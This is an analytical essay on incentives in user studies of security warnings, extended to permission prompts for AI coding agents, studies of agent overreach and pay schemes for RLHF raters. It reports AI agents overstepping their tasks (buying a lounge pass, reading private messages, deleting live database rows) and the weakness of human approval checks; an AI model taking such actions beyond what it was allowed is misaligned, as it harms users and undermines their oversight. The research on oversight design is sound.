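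That explanation could have been an excuse, since people who have just ignored a warning may want to seem more careful than they were. Akhawe and Felt's data help to check it. The two researchers counted responses to more than 25 million warnings of several kinds in May and June 2013, using statistics from Firefox and Chrome users who agreed to share them. The table shows the rates for certificate warnings.

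| Setting | Browser's warning | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, Sunshine and colleagues, bank site | Firefox 2 | 90% |
| Laboratory, Sunshine and colleagues, bank site | Firefox 3 | 55% |
| Laboratory, Sunshine and colleagues, bank site | Internet Explorer 7 | 90% |
| Laboratory, Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, bank site | Firefox 3.5 | 80% |
| Laboratory, Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, bank site | Internet Explorer 7 | 72% |
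| Laboratory, Schechter and colleagues, role play | Internet Explorer 7 | 63–69% |
| Laboratory, Schechter and colleagues, own account | Internet Explorer 7 | 36% |
| Ordinary use, Akhawe and Felt | Firefox in 2013 | 33% |
| Ordinary use, Akhawe and Felt | Chrome in 2013 | 70% |

Firefox offers the closest comparison between laboratory and field, because its 2013 warning was similar, though not identical, to the ones in Firefox 3 and 3.5. People clicked through the 2013 warning 33% of the time in ordinary use, compared with 55% and 80% in laboratory studies of the earlier warnings. This supports the participants who said they would have been more careful at home.

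Chrome's rate of 70% is about as high as most of the laboratory results, but none of the laboratory studies in the table tested Chrome's warning. A laboratory test of that warning might have produced a rate of 95%, so the similar rates don't show that laboratory studies predict Chrome users' behavior well.

Internet Explorer 7's warning produced rates from 36% to 90% in three laboratories, which shows how much the setting matters. Having a real account at stake can't explain the whole range, because Sunshine's participants were also trying to reach their own banks. Schechter's participants had seen two other signs of trouble before the warning appeared, which may have made them suspicious.

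Sunshine and colleagues also varied what people had to lose, by showing the same warnings before a university library's website. Click-through rates were 95% for Firefox 2, 60% for Firefox 3 and 100% for Internet Explorer 7, only 5 to 10 points higher than for the bank. The choice of warning mattered much more in this laboratory, with Firefox 3's rate at least 35 points below the other two. Participants may not have felt that their bank accounts were in danger.

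Even a laboratory study's ranking of warnings may not hold when the participants and procedure change. Firefox's warning did far better than Internet Explorer's in Sunshine's study, but slightly worse in the repeat by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues. The comparison is imperfect because participants in the repeat chose their own browsers, so the two warnings had different kinds of users.

### What a click-through rate counts

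The number of clicks needed to override a warning can't fully explain why people overrode Chrome's warnings more often than Firefox's in ordinary use. It could help explain the difference for certificate warnings, which took three clicks to get past in Firefox and one in Chrome. But warnings about malware and phishing sites took only one click in Firefox and two in Chrome, and people still overrode Chrome's about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth for Firefox's.

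The browsers also differed in what happened after a user overrode a certificate warning. By default, Firefox stored an exception and didn't show the warning again for that site, whereas Chrome showed it on every visit. Suppose a woman visits her employer's badly configured website on 20 days and overrides any warning she sees there because she knows the site is safe. She also sees one warning on an unfamiliar site and leaves. Her decisions about the two sites are the same in either browser, but she overrides one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox and 20 of 21 (95%) in Chrome.

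Field data also don't show whether clicking through a warning was a mistake. Many certificate warnings are false alarms, so the woman in this example is right to continue to her employer's site. The laboratory participants who felt safe were also right, at least in Schechter's study, where the researchers had secretly kept the connection to the bank secure. A high click-through rate in either setting may therefore partly reflect good judgement.

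Responses to malware and phishing warnings are easier to interpret because nearly all of these warnings are correct. In ordinary use, people clicked through 9% to 23% of them, a much lower rate than for certificate warnings. People may have learned which warnings tend to be right, but the warnings also looked different and described different dangers.

Laboratory studies don't always make people look more careless than they are. Akhawe and Felt describe a phishing experiment by Egelman and colleagues in which 60 participants believed they were in a study about shopping. None of those who saw Firefox 2's warning fell for the phishing attack, compared with 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and 90% of those who saw its less intrusive one. The Firefox group did at least as well as ordinary Firefox users did in 2013, though the warning had changed by then. So no fixed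 correction, such as halving the click-through rate, would turn a laboratory result into a prediction for the field.

### A fake attack instead of money

Researchers can also try to make participants afraid for their own computers. In *Using Measures of Risk Perception to Predict Information Security Behavior*, Vance, Anderson and colleagues (2014) asked 62 students to bring their own laptops. The few who forgot borrowed one from a researcher. In interviews afterwards, participants said the risk felt greater on a personal laptop than it would have on a laboratory machine.

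The students thought they were competing with an algorithm at sorting pictures of Batman into photographs and drawings. They had ten seconds for each website. Sometimes a security warning modelled on Chrome's appeared instead of the picture. A student who heeded the warning could not sort that picture and received the penalty for a wrong answer. Unlike the 50-cent experiment, this one therefore penalized students for being careful.

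About halfway through the experiment, a message from an "Algerian hacker" filled the screen, with a ten-second countdown and the words "Say goodbye to your computer". At least seven students closed or switched off their laptops, unplugged the network cable or otherwise stopped the experiment. On average, students rated their concern at 7.5 out of 10.

Students disregarded 73% of the warnings before the attack and 66% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 1 to 15 percentage points. Students saw about seven warnings in each half, so the average student heeded only about half a warning more after the attack.

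Everyone saw the fake attack, so there was no comparison group. Repetition tends to make people less attentive, so the students might have got worse without the attack, which would mean its effect was larger than it seems. But the scoring could also exaggerate the effect. If a student let a warning time out, the researchers counted it as heeded, so anyone too shaken to continue promptly would have looked more careful.

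The high rate before the attack is at least as interesting, because students had little to gain from taking the risk. They could earn one extra credit point, worth 0.025% of a course grade, if they finished the picture task with their performance bar in the green zone and ended a separate card game with a positive balance. The bar started at 100 and was green at 90 or above. An error took off 40 points, and a correct answer added 10. If a student heeded a warning when the bar was full, it fell to 60 and took three correct answers to return to green. Warnings appeared every 10 to 15 websites, so a student could heed nearly all of them and still finish in the green.

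Students overrode nearly three-quarters of the warnings, even though most were using their own computers. The pressure to keep the bar green probably mattered more to them than the tiny reward. This complicates the use of points and counters in studies of warnings. In the 50-cent experiment, a falling counter may have made people more careful than the money alone would have, whereas a similar display here gave people a reason to be careless.

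The similarity between the students' 73% and the 70% for Chrome's certificate warnings in ordinary use is weak evidence that laboratory results match what people do outside. The students' rate is also about three times the rate for Chrome's malware and phishing warnings, and the students had to respond within ten seconds on websites that the researchers had sent them to.

Vance and colleagues also found some evidence that people's responses to simulated losses carry over to how they treat warnings on their own computers. Before the picture task, students played the card game for play money while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Those whose brains responded much more strongly to a rare large loss than to a small frequent one later disregarded fewer warnings. Before the fake attack, this measure explained about 8% of the variation between students in how often they disregarded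 warnings. Answers to questionnaires about risk, which students had completed at least a week earlier, did not predict their behaviour at that stage. The result comes from brain recordings of only a few dozen students.

A fake attack also frightens people. Like the imitation Windows dialog, it can be used only once per person, because few participants would believe a second attack.

### When 97% of prompts get a yes

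AI agents have made decisions like these far more frequent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission first. These prompts resemble warnings, but most of them concern safe actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work. Anthropic concludes that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

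The figure for plans shows that users are willing to say no to the agent, but not that they notice danger better in a plan than in a command. A programmer may reject a plan because it uses a library she dislikes or leaves out a feature. She also has an obvious reason to read it, because a bad plan will waste her time.

The approval rate for commands is even harder to interpret, because a perfectly careful user would also approve almost every command if almost all of them were safe. Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous and that users reject 2.99% of the harmless ones. The table below shows how the overall approval rate depends on users' catch rate, the share of dangerous commands that they stop.

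| Catch rate | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97.01% |
| 13.6% | 97.00% |
| 60% | 96.95% |
| 89% | 96.92% |
| 100% | 96.91% |

Anthropic reports that, in an experiment, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and its automatic check caught 89%. Moving from the lower rate to the higher one changes the overall approval rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. An approval rate of 97% could therefore come from users who catch every dangerous command or from users who catch none.

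We can learn more from approval rates if dangerous prompts are common. If users reject 3% of all prompts and a share *b* of prompts is dangerous, their catch rate can't be higher than 3% divided by *b*. With 10% of prompts dangerous, users could catch at most 30% of them. But at least 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous for the approval rate to prove that users catch no more than 13.6% of them, and Anthropic thinks most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

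People's settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. According to Anthropic, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and 62% have used a mode that skips the prompts or told Claude not to ask again about such commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

These settings also affect which users and commands remain in the approval data. People who dislike prompts may have turned them off, so the remaining users could be more careful than average. Users also tend to turn off prompts for commands they see often, which could leave a higher share of unusual commands. For the same reasons, the rise from 93% to 97% between the two posts doesn't necessarily mean that individual users became less careful.

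### One dangerous command among many

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment created for the study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which replaces the human check with a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only 6 that testers had stopped.

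With this many testers, sampling error is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the human catch rate is about 12% to 16%. The main uncertainty is whether a programmer working on her own project would behave the same way.

The testers were not risking their own code, and Anthropic does not mention any penalty for approving the command. On fixed pay, a tester who approves everything unread earns as much as one who reads every line, and finishes sooner. Testers might also assume, correctly, that a company would not let a paid stranger destroy anything important. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues found the same problem with certificate warnings, and here it probably made the catch rate too low.

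On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, although not on what, so they may have been more alert than a programmer in the middle of a long afternoon. They also did this for a living, which could have made them better at spotting problems or just faster at clicking through studies. The results don't show how far these influences cancelled out.

The browser studies suggest roughly how large the error could be. About 20% of people heeded Firefox's certificate warning in the laboratory of Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, while more than three times as many, 67%, heeded it in ordinary use. If the testers' catch rate was too low by a factor of three, the true rate would be about 41%, still less than half the rate for auto mode. The human figure could therefore be badly wrong without changing the ranking, at least for commands as clearly dangerous as these.

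But auto mode could also have caught more by blocking too much. Anthropic's account of the experiment does not include how often testers or auto mode stopped harmless commands in the same sessions, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects better judgement.

### Did the testers get tired?

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation is the natural explanation, as it is in the laboratory work on pop-up dialogs.

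However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so comparing early and late commands means comparing different people. Anthropic does not report choosing the command's position at random or controlling how many prompts each tester saw. Testers who read every prompt work more slowly and may never reach the fiftieth, so those who saw the command late could have been careless from the start.

Differences between the testers who see the command early and those who see it late could account for the whole decline. Suppose careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and hurried testers catch 5%, however long they have worked. If 60% of those who see the command early are careful, the early catch rate is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5%, or 17%. If everyone who sees it after 50 prompts is hurried, the late catch rate is 5%, even though no tester has become less attentive. In reality, both these differences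 and declining attention probably played a part, but a study would have to assign the position of the command at random to show how much each contributed.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

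An advantage of this evidence is that users had their own work at stake. It also shows that people let seriously harmful actions through outside a study. But it doesn't provide a catch rate, because it doesn't show how many such actions users stopped. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in tasks or experience. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if serious harm was just as common.

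Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most individual users and small teams, so it had an interest in showing that the existing human check works badly. The large gap in the experiment is consistent with the difference in real sessions, but Anthropic chose both the measures and what to report about them. It still recommends that users review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and the earlier post states that auto mode does not replace careful human review of such changes.

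### Deciding in advance

People who tire of answering prompts could write rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in software. Each received a flat $10 to supervise an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, or actions beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

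One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | AI model decided what to ask | Wrote their own rules |
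|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Only 15 of the 148 cases of overreach that went through were approved automatically by an "allow" rule.

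The approval rates in the last row are not fully comparable. People who had chosen "never" for a category no longer saw its prompts, so those still answering them may have been more permissive. But this can't explain why less overreach was blocked in total, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. After a correction for testing several hypotheses, the difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically reliable, but the difference from the group with the AI model did not. Yan added participants only to the group that wrote rules, which weakened the random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

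Participants who had to approve each action caught 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap. The participants' only job was to supervise the assistant, each prompt described the action in plain language, and there were only 18 prompts. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had plenty of opportunities to notice it.

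Their answers also provide a more realistic version of the base-rate example. They approved 94% of necessary actions and 40% of overreach, or about 73% of all actions. If only 1 action in 1,000 had been overreach and they had behaved the same way, they would have approved 94% of all actions, which is within the range that Anthropic reports for real users. So people can reject more than half of all overreach and still have an approval rate that looks like mindless clicking. They might pay less attention, though, if overreach were that rare.

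Overreach is not always harmful, though. In the group that approved everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many people would welcome. About a third bought the lounge pass. Researchers can't tell from a simulated day which approvals people would regret. A participant may have bought the pass because it sounded pleasant and cost her nothing. With her own $25 at stake, she might have refused, or she might have bought it because she had a long wait ahead.

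A short laboratory session also doesn't show the burden of being asked repeatedly. The 35 people who wrote rules mostly chose to decide case by case, and then answered about 11 prompts in about 11 minutes. Users of Claude Code may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, and many have set up rules to avoid them. The two groups also differ in technical skill, but choosing "ask" is easy for someone who won't have to keep answering prompts after the session.

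### What programmers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. All were unpaid volunteers. On a question that allowed more than one answer, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

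A catch rate of 13.6% seems surprisingly low if nearly half of programmers read requests carefully, as they say they do. Some are probably overstating how careful they are, like the people who told Sunshine's team that they would not continue to the website. Others may read a command carefully without recognising that it is dangerous. Programmers may also adjust their care to what is at stake. In the survey, more than three-quarters said they check requests more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 31% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects.

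In the same survey, 82% said they are more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's testers were working in such an environment. If programmers behave as they say, many would reasonably have been more permissive in the testers' place than on their own projects.

Real work also brings pressures that may make people less careful. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Another complained that being asked every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. A programmer with a deadline has more to lose than a paid tester, both from a deleted database and from stopping to read requests.

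## How can a study show that its stakes stand in for real ones?

The simplest check is to compare participants who have something to lose with participants who don't. In the 50-cent experiment, people with a bonus accepted fewer unsigned messages, so it passed this check. But a bonus can change behaviour without making it more like behaviour at home. The table lists five tests, roughly in order of difficulty.

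| Test | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| People with a stake behave differently from people without one | The stake is too small or too easy to forget, or something else matters more to participants |
| Behaviour keeps changing in the same direction as the stake grows | People respond to the presence of a bonus, so the study can't predict the effect of larger losses |
| Participants understood and believed the stakes | Nobody knows what participants thought they were risking |
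| Warning designs rank in the same order as in ordinary use | The study may recommend the wrong warning |
| Rates match ordinary use, after allowing for the base rate and the cost of heeding a false alarm | The study may still compare warnings, but it can't forecast how many people will heed one |

If a stake doesn't affect how participants behave, a bigger one may not either. In *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025), participants attempted three hacking tasks for money and lost all their earlier winnings if they failed one, much as in a reset bonus. They showed no significant loss aversion, and the paper suggests that they cared more about the challenge than the risk.

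A researcher can test whether participants understand the penalty by asking a question before the task starts, such as "How much would you lose if you approved a harmful change now?" Whether they believed in the penalty is best measured after payment, when they have no reason to hide their doubts. The main result should include everyone, even the doubters. Only groups with a stake have a penalty to doubt, so dropping doubters would remove people from those groups alone and undo the random assignment.

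A study of two warnings will rank them correctly half the time by luck. Four warnings can be ranked in 24 ways, so a correct ranking is much more convincing.

Matching absolute rates is hardest because somebody has to audit a sample of real actions to find the harmful ones. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, auditing 100,000 actions will turn up only about 100 harmful ones. Adjusting for the base rate assumes that people catch the same share of harmful actions whether such actions are rare or common. A researcher can check this by showing some participants far fewer harmful actions than others.

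A study that passes these tests with a small stake supports claims only about small risks. Miller takes this position on bonuses and game points. He considers them a reasonable proxy for low-stakes risk and enough to measure whether people rely on a machine.

### A study with an AI assistant

Suppose a researcher wants to know how stakes affect responses to an AI assistant's warnings. She advertises a data-entry job so that participants have a task besides responding to warnings. The job pays $6 for correcting 40 entries in a sports club's membership list, which takes about half an hour. The assistant proposes a change to each entry, and the participant can approve it with one click.

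Participants work at home on their own computers because people in laboratory studies, including *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020), have said that the setting changed their behaviour.

For 12 of the 40 entries, the assistant warns that its change may delete information the club needs. Four of these warnings are justified and eight are false alarms. A participant can check whether a warning is justified by opening the entry's history, which takes about ten seconds. If she heeds a warning, she has to make the correction by hand, which takes an extra 30 seconds. At $12 an hour, heeding a false alarm therefore wastes 10 cents' worth of time in every group.

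The researcher then assigns participants at random to four groups:

| Group | Extra pay | If a participant approves a harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| No stakes | $2 | She loses nothing |
| Hypothetical stakes | $2 | She loses nothing, but the instructions ask her to imagine losing 50 cents |
| Fixed deduction | Starts at $2 | She loses 50 cents |
| Reset bonus | Grows by 5 cents for each entry handled correctly | The bonus falls to zero |

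The money differs across the four groups, but all of them see the same message after approving a harmful change. The researcher also randomises the positions of justified warnings and false alarms so that she can tell whether attention declines.

With the fixed deduction, checking is the best strategy for a participant who cares only about time and money. One warning in three is justified, so approving without looking loses her an average of 16.7 cents per warning. Heeding every warning costs 10 cents of her time. Checking costs an average of 6.7 cents, made up of 3.3 cents of time for each check and another 10 cents in the third of cases where she then has to make the correction herself. In the groups with no money to lose, the cheapest strategy is to approve everything.

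The reset bonus can reach $2 only at the last entry, so participants can't fully earn back a loss. But the researcher can't match the reset bonus to the fixed deduction in every respect. For someone who handles everything else correctly, one error at a random point costs about $1 under the reset rule and 50 cents under the deduction, while four errors cost about $1.60 under the reset rule and $2 under the deduction. If the two groups behave differently, the cause could be the size of the losses as much as the reset.

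Comparing these four groups doesn't show whether behaviour changes with the size of the stake. To test that, the researcher needs more groups with fixed deductions, perhaps of 10 cents and $2.50. Four deductions of $2.50 require an opening balance of $10, which would be expensive to give to hundreds of people. She could instead announce that one participant in five, chosen at random, will receive the balance. March found in *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* that for most participants the size of the payoffs mattered more than the chance of receiving them. That result comes from economic experiments, so it may not hold for penalties attached to warnings.

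### Misses and false alarms

Suppose that participants with no stakes stop 40% of the harmful changes and 10% of the harmless ones that carry a warning. Adding a stake makes people nervous, and they cancel a third of the changes they would otherwise have approved, without looking at them. They now stop 60% of the harmful changes, so their misses fall from 60% to 40%, but they also stop 40% of the harmless ones. A researcher who counted only misses would report a large improvement, although nobody had become better at telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

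A common measure of that ability is *d*′ ("d-prime"). It converts both percentages to positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other, so a person who stops harmful and harmless changes equally often scores zero. In this example, *d*′ falls from about 1.0 to 0.5. Researchers should still report both percentages, because a company may accept more false alarms if the harm is serious enough.

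The study can also record whether participants opened an entry's history before deciding. If a stake increases cancellations but not these checks, it has probably made participants more cautious in general.

Real losses can have a similar effect outside the laboratory. Park and others studied a South Korean health app whose users put down a deposit and could gain or lose money depending on their performance. After a loss, users lowered their deposits instead of improving. Participants in a study of warnings usually can't reduce the stake, but they can avoid losses by declining everything.

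### How many participants?

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Suppose the group with no stakes does equally badly, and the researcher wants to be able to detect an increase to 20%. She chooses a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. She also wants 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. With one harmful item per person, the number needed in each group is approximately

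*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.136, *p*₂ is 0.20 and *p̄* is their average, 0.168. The answer is about 535 people per group, or 2,140 for all four groups. If she compares each of the other groups with the no-stakes group and applies a standard correction for making three comparisons, she needs about 714 per group.

Showing each person four harmful changes reduces the number of people needed, but not by a factor of four, because a person who misses one is more likely to miss the others. If the correlation between a person's responses is 0.3, four responses provide about as much information as 2.1 independent ones, so the study needs about 255 people instead of 535. In the reset group, an error also changes how much a participant has to lose the next time. Analyzing only the first harmful change avoids this problem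 but requires 535 people again.

Testing whether stakes change the ranking of warnings takes a much larger study. A researcher who compares two warnings, each with and without a stake, needs roughly 1,070 people in each of the four groups to detect a change of 6.4 percentage points in one warning's advantage over the other. Small studies that find no such change are therefore weak evidence that stakes do not affect the ranking.

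### Piloting for effort and cheating

Before recruiting thousands of people, a researcher can run a pilot to test whether a bonus makes participants try harder and whether it makes them cheat. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) did this for *ChatBench*, a study in which people answered test questions with a chatbot's help. They wanted participants to behave like users who really need an answer, but worried that a bonus would tempt them to look the answers up elsewhere.

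Their first pilot had 100 participants and no bonus. The second had 60 participants, who answered only maths questions and earned 10 cents for each correct answer. The bonus could reach $1.30, on top of $5 for about 25 minutes' work. The researchers compared the pilots for each combination of three difficulty levels, three AI models and three ways of answering. Participants answered alone, with the chatbot after a first attempt alone, or with the chatbot from the start. Accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of the 27 comparisons, and the average gain was about 3 percentage points. Conversations with the chatbot were also slightly longer with the bonus.

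This is weak evidence of extra effort. If the bonus had no effect and each comparison were an independent coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 8 would occur about 5% of the time. But the same people contributed to several comparisons, so the comparisons were not independent. The researchers also ran the pilots one after the other instead of assigning people to them at random, so the second may have attracted better mathematicians.

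To discourage cheating, Chang and colleagues made participants acknowledge repeatedly that they would not use outside tools, and prevented them from copying the question text. They then looked for signs that people had cheated anyway. The small gain in accuracy reassured them, but a few people cheating could produce a small gain. If 6% of participants looked up every answer and went from 50% correct to 100%, average accuracy would rise by 3 percentage points.

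People with the weakest of the three models also continued to do worse than people with the other two. This is better evidence, because anyone secretly using another chatbot would do equally well whichever model the study provided.

The last check covered 66 cases in which a participant answered incorrectly alone but correctly after using the chatbot. In 63 of them, the new answer matched the chatbot's. But a participant who found the right answer elsewhere would also match the chatbot whenever it was right, so the agreement doesn't rule out cheating.

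In the membership study, participants might cheat by telling each other which changes are harmful. The researcher could catch this by including a few harmful changes whose harm the history doesn't reveal. Honest participants couldn't recognise these, even with a stake. If people with a stake stop more of them but no more of the harmless changes, they have probably seen the answers. If they stop more of both, they are being more cautious about everything.

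### The Incentive-Tuning framework

Kaur and colleagues offer their Incentive-Tuning framework as a standard way to plan and report payments. It has five steps:

1. Decide what the payment is for, such as fair pay, attention or simulated stakes.
2. Set the base pay, using the difficulty of the task, minimum wages, platform recommendations and pilot studies.
3. Decide whether to offer a bonus and, if so, how large it should be, what it should reward and how performance translates into money.
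4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them.
5. Consider whether the scheme did what it was meant to do and how it may have affected the results.

An accompanying template covers the first three steps, with researchers filling in the purpose, the average and median pay, the reasons for the base pay rate, the maximum bonus and the rule for earning it. This would make studies easier to compare. For a study of warnings, the template should also include the share of warnings that were justified, what it cost participants to heed one, and whether the researchers paid what they had announced.

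Kaur and colleagues illustrate the framework with two published experiments. In one, on planning trips with AI advice, participants earned 20 pence for each accurate answer. Kaur's team considered paying more for correct answers when the AI was wrong, which would have discouraged blind reliance. They decided against this because the experiment was measuring how appropriately people rely on AI, and the bonus would have encouraged the behaviour under study. For the same reason, the membership study deducts money for harm instead of paying people to heed warnings.

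Kaur and colleagues did not rerun either example experiment with the revised payments, so they have not shown that the framework changes participants' behaviour or brings it closer to real life. The feedback step can't show this either, because a participant may feel motivated and fairly paid but still treat warnings quite differently from how she treats them at home. Kaur and colleagues leave comparisons with real-world behaviour to future research.

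In *The Wizard of Incentive*, a master's thesis supervised by one of the framework's creators, Macsim (2026) ran a small test of a related tool, an interactive guide to designing payment schemes. Participants designed schemes with and without the guide. It gave structure to the design process but did not fundamentally change their decisions about pay. Their schemes converged on a few common elements, such as types of bonus, but the sums still varied. Macsim evaluated the designs and participants' opinions of the guide, not how workers behave under the resulting schemes.

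### Matching a sum of money to a real risk

Neither the framework nor the guide can show what loss in a study is equivalent to a stolen password or a deleted database. Busse and colleagues left this problem open in 2019. There still seems to be no published study that calibrates a monetary loss against a real security or AI risk by comparing how people behave under each, though one may exist in a neighbouring field under another name.

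Busse and colleagues cite an experiment in which most participants agreed to sell personal information for 25 cents, and another in which almost all shoppers gave a shop their birth date and income to save €1 on a DVD. By that standard, 50 cents is a generous substitute for a privacy breach. But unlike someone who installs malware, people who sell their data know what they are giving up and to whom. The price they accept is therefore weak evidence of how carefully they will read a warning.

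*How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (2022) comes closer to a calibration, although it concerns slow computers instead of security. In one experiment, the researchers slowed down participants' own devices for a week or more and used real payments to find out how much compensation people wanted. The researchers regard these answers as a "ground truth". In a cheaper simulation, participants experienced a slow device for part of a 30-minute session and then answered questions. Running both versions makes it possible to check the simulation against the real slowdown. However, the researchers needed many months to find enough people willing to have their devices slowed down, and people willing to put their files at real risk would be even harder to find.

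A more practical method is to adjust the stake until people in the study behave like people outside it. Suppose participants in the membership study catch 20% of harmful changes with a deduction of 10 cents, 30% with 50 cents and 40% with $2.50. In an audit of a real assistant with similar warnings, base rates and costs, users catch 35%. The catch rate in the study rises by 10 percentage points each time the deduction is multiplied by five, so the matching deduction is midway between 50 cents and $2.50 on a logarithmic scale, at about $1.12. That would be the sum that produces the same amount of care under those conditions, not the value users place on their data.

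One match proves little, because a researcher who is free to choose the stake can often find one that reproduces a single number. A proper test keeps the deduction at $1.12 and predicts how users will respond to a different warning. The method fails before that test if participants never catch more than 32% however much they stand to lose, because then no deduction will reproduce the 35% seen in ordinary use.

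## What does this mean for paying people who rate AI outputs?

Developers pay raters to judge AI outputs and use the judgements to train or evaluate models. A typical rater sees a request with two answers and picks the better or safer one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the original model so its answers score highly on the reward model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

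A common kind of reward model scores each answer and assumes that people prefer the higher-scoring answer more often as the gap between the scores grows. If the gap is *d*, the predicted share of people who prefer that answer is 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*). *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless rater as someone who judges some pairs properly and tosses a coin for the rest. Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer answer A. If raters toss a coin half the time, only 70% of their choices will favour A, and the gap that the reward model learns will shrink from about 2.2 to 0.85.

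This kind of carelessness weakens the signal without reversing it, so collecting more ratings helps. A payment rule that pushes every rater towards the same mistake is more dangerous, because extra ratings only repeat the mistake.

In a study of warnings, a bonus stands in for harm to the participant. A rater's pay is real income, but a harmful output hurts somebody else, and the rater may never hear about it. The developer's problem is therefore different from the researcher's. The pay has to make raters weigh each kind of error sensibly, but it doesn't have to feel like a harm such as a wiped disk.

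### Pay for time and pay for items

Hourly pay gives raters no reason to rush, but no financial reason to concentrate either. Paying per item encourages them to skim, because they earn more by finishing faster.

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project that paid outside workers per conversation and internal staff by the hour. The researchers think that paying per conversation encouraged quantity and could reduce quality. Of the outside workers' conversations that internal staff rejected, 74% had at least one automated comment showing that the worker had not followed the instructions on complexity. But the two groups differed in more than pay, so the project can't show how much the payment scheme affected quality.

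A flat fee for a whole job works like pay per item in that people who work more slowly earn less per hour. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers set the fee so that someone who took the median time in a pilot would earn $15 an hour. If the pilot was representative, about half of the participants would earn less than that, including some of the most careful.

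A guaranteed minimum reduces this penalty. The annotators in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) received £3, £5 or £8 per transcript, depending on its length, and a top-up if this came to less than £12.71 an hour. For a £3 transcript, the top-up starts after about 14 minutes, so an annotator who spends 20 minutes receives £4.24 in total. Working faster still pays more per hour, since an annotator who finishes the same transcript in 10 minutes earns the equivalent of £18 an hour.

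### Test questions with known answers

A developer can mix in "golden questions", whose answers are already known, and pay a bonus to raters who get them right. Raters who can't tell which questions are tests have to be careful with all of them to earn the bonus.

There seem to be few experiments on pay for preference ratings. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which 90 people picked the safer answer to each of nine requests. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the others, while for the rest they included a line stating which answer to choose. The table shows accuracy on the remaining seven questions.

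| Golden questions | People who passed both | People who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Stated which answer to choose | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking questions better identify good raters and may encourage more care. But the gaps differ by only 4 points, and the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points because there were so few people and questions. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether a bonus improves ratings.

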